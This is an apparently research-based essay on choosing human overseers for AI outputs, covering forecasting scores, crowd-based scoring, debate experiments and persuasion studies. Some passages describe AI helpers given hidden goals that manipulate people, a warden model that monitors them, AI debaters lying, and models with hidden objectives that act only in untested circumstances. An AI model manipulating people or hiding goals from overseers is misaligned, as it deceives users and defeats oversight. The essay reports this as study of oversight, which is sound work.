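Employers often ask candidates to explain an answer, and forecasting tournaments can show which kinds of explanation tend to accompany accurate forecasts. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) studied 2,284 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and compared the 500 most accurate with the 500 least accurate. The accurate forecasters wrote longer explanations, expressed more uncertainty, quoted outside sources more often and referred more to past events. The less accurate forecasters wrote more about the present and future and used more emotional language.

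A computer model given only the text correctly identified which group a person belonged to about 70% of the time. This overstates how well it would do with ordinary applicants, because the comparison leaves out everyone in the middle. When Zong and colleagues compared the top and bottom 1,000, which covers most of the users, accuracy fell to about 65%.

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, defined sixty patterns of reasoning and predicted in advance how each would relate to accuracy. The patterns include statistical reasoning, such as working out a base rate from similar cases, and simplification bias, such as reducing a complicated situation to one cause. A language model rated each explanation for every pattern on a three-point scale, and a statistical method combined the ratings into one score. The researchers applied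 this to more than 55,000 explanations from the Good Judgment Project, then tested the same scoring on a separate set of forecasts. The table shows correlations with accuracy, so here a higher number is better.

| | Single forecasts | Forecasters, over a season |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's score | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Older text-analysis methods | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Language model's score, separate data | 0.16 | 0.46 |

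The forecasters in the second column of figures had each explained at least ten forecasts in the season. A single explanation is much less informative, because with a correlation of 0.19, picking the better of two would identify the more accurate forecast only about 56% of the time. An employer assessing a candidate should therefore ask for ten short explanations instead of one long one. Even with ten or more explanations, the scores were better at flagging likely poor performers than at finding the very best, as with the cognitive tests.

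Human readers did worse than the language model on the part of the project's data where Karvetski and colleagues could compare the two. For single forecasts, readers' ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the model's score. For forecasters, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.50. Readers seem to have been impressed by length. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count, although length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of single forecasts. In the separate data, readers matched the language model on single forecasts.

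Unlike the project's forecasters, a candidate today can ask a chatbot to add a base rate and two counterarguments to any forecast. Letting a model choose the people who will oversee it is also somewhat risky, because its blind spots could affect the choice. The scores were stable across different language models, so a developer could use another company's model, though the two models may still share some blind spots.

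### Comparing candidates with the crowd

The average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it. An employer could therefore use the average in place of the outcome and score candidates against it immediately. Measures that compare people's answers with other people's are called intersubjective scores.

Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, use an expected Brier score. They work out what a person would score under each possible outcome, then average the results, giving each the weight that the crowd's forecast gives it. Suppose a candidate gives a student a 15% chance of finishing a dissertation by the end of the year, and the crowd gives 25%. On the doubled scale, the calculation is:

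- If the student finishes: (0.15 − 1)² + (0.85 − 0)² = 1.445
- If the student doesn't: (0.15 − 0)² + (0.85 − 1)² = 0.045
- Expected score: 0.25 × 1.445 + 0.75 × 0.045 = 0.395

A candidate who also said 25% would get 0.375, the best possible score on this question. In general, for a candidate's forecast p and a crowd forecast c:

Expected Brier score = 2(p − c)² + 2c(1 − c)

The second term is the same for everyone who answers the question, so the formula ranks candidates on any one question only by their distance from the crowd, even though it looks like a measure of accuracy. Another version, the distance proxy score, uses only the first term.

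Himmelstein and colleagues tested these scores on 175 people who each made five rounds of forecasts about events such as the 2020 US presidential election. Both versions had a correlation of 0.66 with the ordinary Brier score on the same questions. To see whether they predicted accuracy on other questions, the researchers split the 11 questions into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways. The average correlation was 0.44 for the distance score and 0.43 for the expected Brier score. These lower figures are the relevant ones for selection, because the 0.66 comes from comparing two scores for the same forecasts. If the crowd happened to be right about those events, anyone close to it must have been right too.

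The results were better with more questions. In the Good Judgment Project, with about 21 questions in each half, Atanasov and Himmelstein found that the scores' correlation with accuracy was 0.69 on the same questions and 0.60 on others. Scores based only on people's first forecasts, which an employer could calculate within days, still had a correlation of 0.52 on other questions. Actual accuracy was a better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.75, so waiting for the outcomes would have improved the prediction, but not hugely.

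Like the tests above, proxy scores seem best at identifying people to avoid. Himmelstein and colleagues found that the scores were mainly useful for filtering out forecasters who made large errors. A single top scorer was roughly as accurate as the average of a much larger group, but groups of top scorers weren't clearly more accurate than larger groups chosen at random.

People in both studies were trying to predict events, but candidates who knew that the employer would score them against the crowd could simply guess what the crowd would say. Reciprocal scoring makes this guess the task by asking people to estimate the consensus of a separate group, such as forecasters with excellent records, and scoring them on the squared distance from it. A candidate who says 30% when the consensus is 20% scores 0.01. Because the method needs no outcomes, researchers can use it for questions that won't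 resolve for decades, including the risk of human extinction.

When reciprocal scoring is used to choose judges, candidates who think the experts are wrong must hide this to score well. In *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters* (2024), participants instead gave their own forecast, then predicted what an average forecaster and a superforecaster would say. A candidate can therefore write "80%, but the superforecasters will say 10%". If the prediction about the superforecasters is correct, the candidate at least understands the view they are rejecting.

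### Correcting for an unreliable reference

Proxy scores treat the crowd as unbiased. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to score people against a reference that is sometimes wrong, as long as one knows how often. Let e₁ be how often the reference calls a true claim false, and e₀ how often it calls a false claim true. Let S₁ be the Brier score that the candidate would get if the claim were true, and S₀ the score if it were false. A correction that works is to give the candidate this score when the reference calls the claim true:

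[(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

and this one when the reference calls it false:

[(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

Suppose the reference is a panel that misjudges 20% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and a candidate gives a claim a 90% chance of being true. The candidate's ordinary (undoubled) Brier score would be 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it's false. The corrected score is −0.257 if the panel calls the claim true and 1.077 if the panel calls it false. If the claim is true, the panel calls it true 80% of the time, so the candidate's average corrected score is 0.8 × (−0.257) + 0.2 × 1.077 = 0.01, the same as the ordinary score. The panel's mistakes cancel out on average, but single scores vary widely, so the tester needs many questions.

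Atanasov and Himmelstein report that surrogate scores were slightly better than proxy scores at picking top forecasters in tests on 14 datasets. Surrogate scores depend on the panel's error rates, which an employer rarely knows. Liu and Chen estimate these rates by comparing the raters' answers with one another. Their method requires knowing whether true or false claims are more common, and it assumes that each rater's error rates stay the same from task to task.

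Dawid and Skene had published an influential method for this kind of estimate in 1979. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each label the same 1,000 AI outputs as good or bad, and nobody knows the correct labels. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that half the outputs are good and that each rater is equally likely to get a good or a bad one wrong. (The full method estimates these things too.)

| Verdicts | Number of outputs |
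|---|---|
| All three agree | 440 |
| Ana disagrees with the others | 120 |
| Ben disagrees with the others | 140 |
| Cara disagrees with the others | 300 |

The method can start by assuming that the majority is always right, which would make Ana 88% accurate, Ben 86% and Cara 70%. It then uses these figures to calculate how likely each majority verdict is to be right. When Ben and Cara outvote Ana, the chance is only about 66%, because Cara is the weakest rater. Using these chances instead of assuming the majority is always right changes the accuracy estimates to about 86%, 84% and 63%. The computer repeats the two steps until the figures settle at 90% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 60% for Cara.

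With only three raters, it is possible to check this directly. Ana and Ben agree on 74% of outputs, Ana and Cara on 58%, and Ben and Cara on 56%. If their errors are independent, then for each pair, twice the agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of the two raters' values of (2 × accuracy − 1). Solving for Ana gives:

2 × accuracy − 1 = √(0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12) = 0.8

Her accuracy is therefore 90%. The method rates Ana above Ben because she agrees with Cara slightly more often than he does. If errors are independent, the more accurate of two raters will agree more often with any third person who does better than chance. On the 120 outputs where the others outvote Ana, she now has a 60% chance of being right, and they have a 40% chance. The method can therefore side with a minority if the pattern of agreement on other cases suggests that the minority is accurate enough.

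The agreement rates would be the same if Ana, Ben and Cara were right only 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, so the method has to assume that raters are generally better than chance. It also needs enough cases, because small changes in the agreement rates can shift the estimates a lot.

### When the crowd shares an error

These calculations fail if raters make the same mistakes. Suppose Ben and Cara are each right 60% of the time but always give the same answer, perhaps because both learned the subject from the same flawed textbook or both use the same chatbot. Ana is still right 90% of the time, and her errors are unrelated to theirs. Ben and Cara agree on every output, and Ana agrees with each of them on 58%. The same formula now gives estimated accuracies of 100% for Ben and Cara and 58% for Ana, so an employer who trusted it would reject the only good judge of the three.

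Proxy and reciprocal scores directly reward closeness to the group, so they penalise a lone judge who is right when the group is wrong. Scoring people against the best forecasters has the same problem, though less directly. A surrogate score can correct for a biased reference only if the bias is estimated correctly, and that estimate fails when raters share errors.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy designed the "surprisingly popular" method to find the right answer when most people are wrong. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method then selects the answer that is more common than people predicted.

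Suppose 100 reviewers check a proof with a subtle flaw. They all know from experience that 95% of reviewers would pass a correct proof, and that 65% would pass one with a flaw like this. They initially think the proof is as likely to be correct as not. 65 reviewers miss the flaw and call the proof correct, and 35 find it. By Bayes' theorem, those who call the proof correct should predict that about 83% of reviewers will do the same. Those who found the flaw should predict about 69%, because they know it's easy to miss. The average prediction is about 78%, but only 65% call the proof correct. "Flawed" is therefore more popular than the reviewers predicted, so the method picks it even though most of them called the proof correct.

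This works because nobody is sure whether the proof is correct. When people predict what share of the group will call it correct, their predictions therefore fall between the 95% they would expect for a correct proof and the 65% they would expect for a flawed one. The actual share is always at one end of this range, so the true answer gets a larger share of the votes than the average prediction gave it.

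A related method, the Bayesian truth serum, scores people as well as answers. One part of the score is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares. In the example, each reviewer who found the flaw gets about +0.50 and each of the others about −0.18. A second part rewards accurate predictions of other people's answers. Unlike a proxy score, the Bayesian truth serum can favour members of a well-informed minority. Liu and Chen describe it as a way to make people report honestly even when they think most others disagree.

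Atanasov and Himmelstein note that the surprisingly popular method has produced better results on questions whose obvious answer is wrong. It helps with a shared error only if some people recognise it and expect others not to. It would have done little to correct physicists' belief in the aether while nearly all of them held it and expected their colleagues to hold it too. It can also reward a false belief. If 10% of reviewers misunderstand a rule and reject a correct proof, while everyone expects only 3% to reject it, the method will treat rejection as the correct answer because it is more common than expected.

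Candidates may not answer honestly. When a score compares people's answers with their peers' answers, the usual proofs show that a person does best by being honest if everyone else is honest. But if all the candidates agree to approve every output, a score based on agreement also gives them top marks. Liu and Chen cite experiments in which participants settled on dishonest strategies more often than on honest ones.

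The method is also of little use for a judge whose answer no one else shares. In a group of 20 candidates, one dissenter is 5% of the group. That is more than expected if the group predicted 3%, but not if it predicted 7%, and 20 people's guesses are unlikely to be precise enough to tell 3% from 7%.

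## Trying candidates on AI outputs with known answers

In a work-sample trial, candidates do the real job on cases whose answers the testers know. This is fairer to lone dissenters than comparing candidates with the crowd, because a dissenter who is right still scores well. Testers also don't have to guess how far skill at forecasting or number puzzles carries over to judging AI outputs. The main limitation is that a trial can't cover questions nobody can answer yet, which are where oversight matters most.

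### Building the trial

Testers can partly overcome this limitation by withholding information from candidates. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. The debaters had the full story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations. General knowledge helped little with invented plots, and in 91% of debates the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%.

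Someone who hasn't read a story could understand it in an hour, but the overseer of a very advanced system may be unable to follow its reasoning at all. Specialist questions come closer to that situation. Recchia and colleagues gave non-specialists questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. A developer hiring chemists would need chemistry questions that the candidates couldn't easily answer alone.

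The wrong answers have to be tempting. Michael and colleagues used questions that most readers had got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader had got right with unlimited time. For each question, they gave the judge the correct answer and the wrong answer that earlier readers had most often named as the best decoy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and removed those whose style gave the answer away.

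Testers can also plant errors in correct AI outputs, but clumsy errors make the trial too easy. In part of the experiment by Michael and colleagues, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong in half the cases. When the adviser was GPT-4, judges did better if it argued for the wrong answer (87% correct) than for the right one (74%), probably because it lied badly. Human advisers lied much better, and judges were right only 60% of the time when a human argued for the wrong answer. A candidate who passes a trial full of clumsy lies may therefore fail against a more skilful system. Real mistakes by strong models make better test items, as long as a specialist has confirmed them.

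The share of correct outputs matters too. A trial in which half the outputs are wrong tests candidates on many errors, but they soon learn to expect errors and may look harder than they would at work. If only 2% are wrong, which might be realistic, a 300-item trial contains just six errors. One compromise is to make 20% wrong. Those 60 errors would be enough to estimate a catch rate of about 80% to within roughly 10 percentage points. Finalists could then work a few paid shifts in which errors are as rare as in the job.

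### Sensitivity and bias

Two judges can be equally accurate and make opposite mistakes. Suppose Dora and Emil each check 100 wrong outputs and 100 good ones.

| | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 95 | 75 |
| Good outputs flagged | 25 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Sensitivity | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Bias | −0.49 | +0.49 |

Sensitivity is how well a judge tells right from wrong, and bias is a leaning towards accepting or rejecting. Signal detection theory calculates them from the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs flagged) and the false-alarm rate (the share of good outputs flagged):

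Sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Bias = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is about 1.64. A sensitivity of 0 means the judge flags good and wrong outputs equally often. A positive bias means the judge leans towards accepting outputs, and a negative one towards rejecting them.

Dora and Emil are equally sensitive, but they would perform very differently at work. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, Dora misses five of them and raises 225 false alarms, while Emil misses 25 and raises 45. Emil is then right 93% of the time and Dora 77%. Dora may be the better choice, though, where a missed error does great harm.

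Bias is probably easier to correct than sensitivity. A developer could tell Dora to flag less readily and Emil to flag more readily, and if both lost their bias, each would be right about 88% of the time on the original test. Such instructions wouldn't help a judge who can't tell good outputs from wrong ones, so it makes sense to select for sensitivity first and then adjust the bias to suit the job.

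Measuring either one takes a lot of items. Suppose testers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between a judge who is right 80% of the time and one who is right 90% of the time, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of items each judge needs is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.1² ≈ 200

Distinguishing a judge who catches 80% of wrong outputs from one who catches 90% takes about 200 wrong outputs, on top of the good ones. It could take as few as 80 if both judges see the same items and the better judge misses only items that the other also misses. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, each judgement took about 11 minutes. At that speed, the 200 wrong outputs alone would take about 37 hours, so a serious trial would require about a week of paid work.

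### When the answer key is wrong

Even widely used tests have faulty answer keys. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI (2026) published a revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI models can fix bugs in real software. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole test, had faulty checks that reject correct solutions (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

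Errors in the answer key lower the best judges' scores the most. Suppose a trial has 100 items with two possible verdicts each, and the key is wrong on 10 of them at random. A judge who is right 95% of the time will score about 86%, because nearly all of their verdicts on those 10 items will be correct but marked wrong. A judge who is right 80% of the time will score about 74%. Someone who guesses will score 50% with or without the errors. The gap between the first two judges shrinks from 15 points to 12, so detecting it takes more items.

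If the errors in an answer key aren't random, they can put candidates in the wrong order. Suppose 10 of the key's 100 answers are wrong because of a misconception that is common in the field. Gita doesn't share it and is right on 95% of the items, so she scores 86%. Finn does share it, so he gets credit for all 10. If he is right on 85% of the other 90, he scores 86.5% and beats Gita, although he was right on only 76.5% of the items.

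An answer key like the one in SWE-bench Verified would also distort the measurement of bias. It would label some correct programs as wrong, so a judge who rightly accepted them would seem too lenient. A developer might then tell that judge to be stricter and cause the judge to reject correct programs.

To find such errors, testers can look for items on which several strong candidates disagree with the key. They can then ask a specialist to settle each item without revealing which answer is official. Testers should apply any correction to every candidate's score. Letting candidates report a faulty question and explain the fault would also help, since noticing faults is part of the job.

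Michael and colleagues asked debaters to rate the official answer after each debate. The ratings suggested that even an ideal judge would match the official answer only about 92.5% of the time, and bad questions contributed to 13% of the wrong verdicts in human debates. The judges' task was to find the answer the question writer had marked as correct, so guessing what the writer had in mind could help them. Anyone choosing overseers should try not to reward that skill, because an overseer who is good at guessing what the employer believes may repeat the employer's mistakes.

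### Screening by agreement with researchers

A developer without known answers can test candidates against its own staff's judgements. OpenAI chose the people who would rate answers from InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, partly by how often they agreed with its researchers.

Comparing candidates' answers with the researchers' can show that candidates understand the instructions and aren't clicking at random. It also works well when the developer's policy is the standard, for example on which jokes a chatbot should refuse to tell. But it can't identify anyone who judges better than the researchers. If the researchers are right 90% of the time, a perfect candidate agrees with them on 90% of items, while a candidate who makes exactly the same mistakes agrees on 100%.

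More recent projects have used a mixture of filters, as OpenAI did for GDPval. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) cut 30 recruits to 21 based on how well they agreed with one another and how good their explanations were. The researchers deliberately ignored who had the most correct answers, because debate is meant for questions without an answer key. This makes the experiment more realistic, but the published accuracy figures cover only the recruits who passed, so they don't show how much the filter helped.

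For one experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired freelancers who had already done a miniature version of the task. This resembled a work-sample trial, but the freelancers had to show that they were prompt, committed and cooperative, not that they were right. At least one later passed the work on to somebody else. For another experiment, they required a 97% approval rate on Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies. An approval rate measures how often earlier clients accepted a person's work, and clients who can't tell good verdicts from bad ones will accept both.

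### Experiments with human judges

Three experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. They show how well people judge on average, but give much less evidence about which people judge well.

| Experiment | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy | Sessions per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 | 84% | 74% | About 22, including sessions with AI debaters |
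| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | 21 | 88% | 78% | About 45 |
| Rahman and colleagues, AI debaters | 68 | 70.1% | 60.0% | About 7 consultancies and 9 debates |

Michael and colleagues report the clearest differences between individuals. Their two best judges made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. If the two judged 18 debates each, someone with a true accuracy of 84% would have about a 4% chance of getting them all right. Even if all 19 participants had that accuracy and judged 18 debates each, there would be only about a 20% chance that two or more would make no mistakes. This is weak evidence that the judges differed in ability and not just in luck, and six of the participants were on the research team.

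The mistakes in that experiment suggest what a good judge does differently. Of the wrong verdicts in human debates, 38% involved a judge who overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, and 25% involved one who stopped after a single round. (A verdict could have several causes.) Judges were also sometimes overconfident: when they were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time. A trial could record these habits separately, because a developer can require a second round but can't easily make an inattentive judge attentive.

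Khan and colleagues also used questions about stories, with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater. Without any debate or adviser, people got 60% right. Letting judges ask questions during the debate made no difference to their accuracy, even though it had seemed to help in Irving and Askell's informal trial. Judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy than in the earlier experiment. In debates where judges only read the transcript, dropping verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges got 94% of those right. A judge who knows when to pass a case on could be very useful. But the most common cause of wrong verdicts was a weak argument from the honest debater, so better judges could have prevented only some of them.

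Rahman and colleagues chose judges for their beliefs instead of their skill. From 650 applicants, they took 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points, from 64.2% to 71.1% for mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% for sceptics. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate, although the difference among sceptics could be due to chance. The gap was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy reduced their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. The conference abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, which adds claims about climate change, gives debate's overall advantage over consultancy as 4 to 10%.

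The published figures also make it possible to calculate how often judges ended up siding with a right or a wrong consultant.

| Judges | Sided with a consultant who was right | Sided with a consultant who was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 86% | 71% |
| Sceptical | 82% | 53% |

Both groups tended strongly to accept what they heard. The sceptics were nearly as willing as the others to accept good advice and considerably better at rejecting bad advice. This suggests that a judge with the orthodox opinion isn't necessarily safer when an AI system is the only source of arguments. It doesn't show that sceptics make better judges in general, since the two groups did about equally well in debates.

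Some AI judges did better than people. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o a persona that matched a participant's background and beliefs, and let the debaters see it, the AI judge was right in 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Developers still have reasons to use human judges. GPT-4o was also the debater, and a model may overlook errors that it would make itself. The human judges also hadn't passed any test of skill, so their figure is an average, not the best that people can do.

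Each person judged about nine debates, which was too few to identify the best judges. A judge with a true accuracy of 70% would get at least eight of nine right about 20% of the time, and four or fewer right about 10% of the time.

### Deference, confirmation bias and private knowledge

In debate and consultancy experiments, the judge knows that either answer could be right, whereas in ordinary oversight the judge usually knows what the AI system said and that it is usually correct. Recchia and colleagues tested people in the latter situation. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, after learning that it was right most of the time but not always. They got 55% right alone and 71% right after talking to the model, but would have got 75% right by accepting its original answers.

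Each person had one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 people (about 38%) got that question right. In 20 of those cases, the model simply switched to the correct answer and argued for it. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning. Their questioning looks like real skill at judging, but it might not work against a system that lies consistently.

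Among the reasoning tests that predict forecasting accuracy, numeracy (0.25) and syllogisms (0.15) correlated weakly with accuracy on this task, and a version of the cognitive reflection test had no significant correlation. Four questions per person is a very noisy measure of skill, so the true relationships may be stronger. However, numeracy no longer predicted accuracy once the analysis controlled for other factors. For now, these results are a reason not to replace a trial on AI outputs with reasoning tests.

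In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and this was also true of those who were paid $15 for each correct answer. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The freelancers may have treated every true detail they could confirm as support for the whole answer. Half of them also had a list of research questions written by GPT-4, but they were no more accurate (73%, compared with 74% for the others).

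The spread of scores is more useful for anyone choosing judges. If people were equally good, luck would give their scores on 48 questions a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The scores of the freelancers who saw GPT-4's answers had standard deviations of 4 and 6 points, so they are no evidence of lasting differences in skill. But the scores of ten other people, who answered the questions without AI help, had a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of them got 90% and 88% right, beating all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others got 50% and 58%.

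Ten people are too few to be sure, and Recchia and colleagues didn't assign them to this group at random. But a plausible explanation is that good and bad judges are hard to tell apart when both rely on the same AI system. Testers should therefore ask candidates for a verdict both before and after they see the system's answer. They should also report scores separately for the items the system gets wrong, because candidates can't do well on those by deferring to it.

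Candidates can also score highly because of knowledge unrelated to their judgement. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' successful trial of AI assistance and concluded that participants probably did well partly by answering the questions they knew themselves and trusting the model on the rest. On the factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right.

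Suppose a judge knows the answers to 30% of the questions and accepts the model's answer on the rest. If the model is right on 60% of questions, whether or not the judge knows the answer, the judge will be right 72% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6). That is 12 points better than the model, even though the judge hasn't evaluated any arguments. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same strategy adds only 1.5 points. A trial should therefore establish what candidates already know, and give most weight to the questions they couldn't answer alone.

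None of these experiments shows that judging skill carries over from one task to another. A judge who did well on science fiction might do no better than average on contract law. To find out, a developer could give the same people about 200 items in each of two fields and compare how they rank in each. Until somebody does this, it is safest to assume that a trial measures skill only at the kind of work it contains.

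### Resistance to persuasion

Someone who can find mistakes in a finished report may still be persuaded in a conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change online volunteers' opinions about British policy. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes, managed about 8 points. Among volunteers who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

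Most policy questions have no known correct answer, so a change of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake. It is more worrying for oversight that the volunteers hardly noticed false claims. Their sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did.

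Knowing the subject may offer some protection against AI persuasion. The AI systems beat human persuaders by 5.4 points among volunteers who knew more about an issue and by 7.0 points among those who knew less. But these figures compare AI persuaders with human ones, so they don't show how well knowledgeable people resist AI. A developer would learn more by testing candidates' resistance directly.

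One way to test candidates is to ask for a verdict, let them talk to an AI system that argues for a randomly chosen answer, and then ask again. Rahman and colleagues used this method in their consultancy sessions. When judges began with the right answer and the AI consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49% kept their answer. When judges began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 75% changed their minds. Testers need both figures, because a judge who never changes their mind would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and a judge who always believes the consultant would do the opposite.

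Candidates should take the test in the format they will use at work. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI systems wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost at once. When the researchers limited an AI system to about 55 words per message and human writing speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against the AI. Developers could impose a similar limit on systems that argue with overseers, but a candidate who does well under the limit might still fail without it.

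Help from another AI system can also reduce manipulation. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, gave 120 people four tasks, such as choosing between two job candidates or deciding which files a coding assistant could open. In two randomly chosen tasks, the AI helping them had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate. It achieved this goal 65.4% of the time. Some people might have made the same choice without pressure, so the figure overstates how many it manipulated.

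Other participants had a warden, a second AI model that read the conversation and privately warned them about possible manipulation. The hidden goal succeeded only 30.4% of the time, even though the warden was weaker than the model it monitored and couldn't block messages. The warden also made people somewhat too suspicious, and the success rate of honest helpers fell by 8.6 points. The rate for dishonest helpers fell by 35 points. If the warden had only made people more cautious, the two falls would probably have been similar, so this suggests that it mainly helped people tell honest helpers from dishonest ones.

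This design could be used to test overseers if each person did many more tasks. Each participant met only two dishonest helpers, which is far too few to rank anyone. Candidates who will have a warden at work should take the test both with and without one. A person who does well only with the warden may be following its warnings without checking them, and the tasks with honest helpers would show whether they can recognise a false alarm.

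## Validating judgement when outcomes are rare, delayed or irreversible

A work-sample trial needs correct answers to score candidates against. When candidates judge whether a new AI system could cause a catastrophe, those answers may never be available, because the catastrophe may be too rare to occur during any trial, may lie decades ahead, or may leave nobody able to learn from it. A single question can have all three problems, but each problem needs its own remedy.

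### Rare events

Suppose Kira gives each of a series of unrelated factories a 10% chance of a serious accident this year, and Leo gives each a 1% chance. Kira therefore thinks each factory is 90% likely to get through the year safely, and Leo thinks it 99% likely. By Bayes' theorem, each factory that does so multiplies the odds that Leo is right rather than Kira by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. It takes 32 safe factories in a row to produce 20-to-1 evidence in Leo's favour (1.1³² ≈ 21).

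But an accident multiplies the odds in Kira's favour by 10. The table shows how the results change as the estimates get smaller.

| Estimates | Non-events in a row for 20-to-1 evidence | Non-events that one event cancels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% against 1% | 32 | About 24 |
| 1% against 0.1% | About 330 | About 250 |
| 0.1% against 0.01% | About 3,300 | About 2,600 |

These figures assume that the events are independent, which is often untrue of AI systems. If a model has a hidden objective that it acts on only in circumstances nobody has yet created, a million uneventful conversations with it may provide little more evidence than one. Few developers will ever have 330 separate systems to observe.

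The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.98 and someone who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998, even though the second estimate was ten times lower. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophes. This is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened, so the two people would score 4.6 and 6.9 (lower is better for both kinds of score). The difference between two people's total log scores measures the same kind of evidence as the table. But the log score doesn't make that evidence arrive sooner, and it gives an infinitely bad score to anyone who gives zero probability to an event that happens.

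It's also hard to find out what probability a person has in mind. Forecasters in Tetlock's study chose from a scale with steps of 10 percentage points and were told to round down to zero if they were closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all their answers were zero, and someone who meant 4% gave the same answer as someone who meant 0.004%. A finer scale may not be enough. In a survey of the public about human extinction, people who answered in odds (such as 1 in 1,000) gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Replying to a comment about this under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised its researchers, and guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible. If the wording of a question can shift an answer this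 much, a gap between 1% and 0.1% may be weak evidence of who has better judgement.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Some important outcomes take years to arrive, even if they are not especially rare. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, partly to find out whether accuracy on short-term questions is evidence of accuracy on long-term ones. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two years and others about whether humanity would survive until 2100. They went through four stages of discussion and could earn money for persuading others as well as for forecasting well.

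The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Some participants blamed the format, in which strangers exchanged written comments, often with more than a week between replies.

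*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a less flattering explanation, which is that people may look harder for evidence that confirms their views when an outcome is less likely to embarrass them soon. Those most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. If this explanation is right, delay affects how people forecast as well as how they can be tested. Someone who forecasts carefully when the answer is due in six months might be less careful when it is due in 2100.

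By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how the participants did. The largest surprises concerned AI. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to four outcomes that later happened. Three were scores on tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

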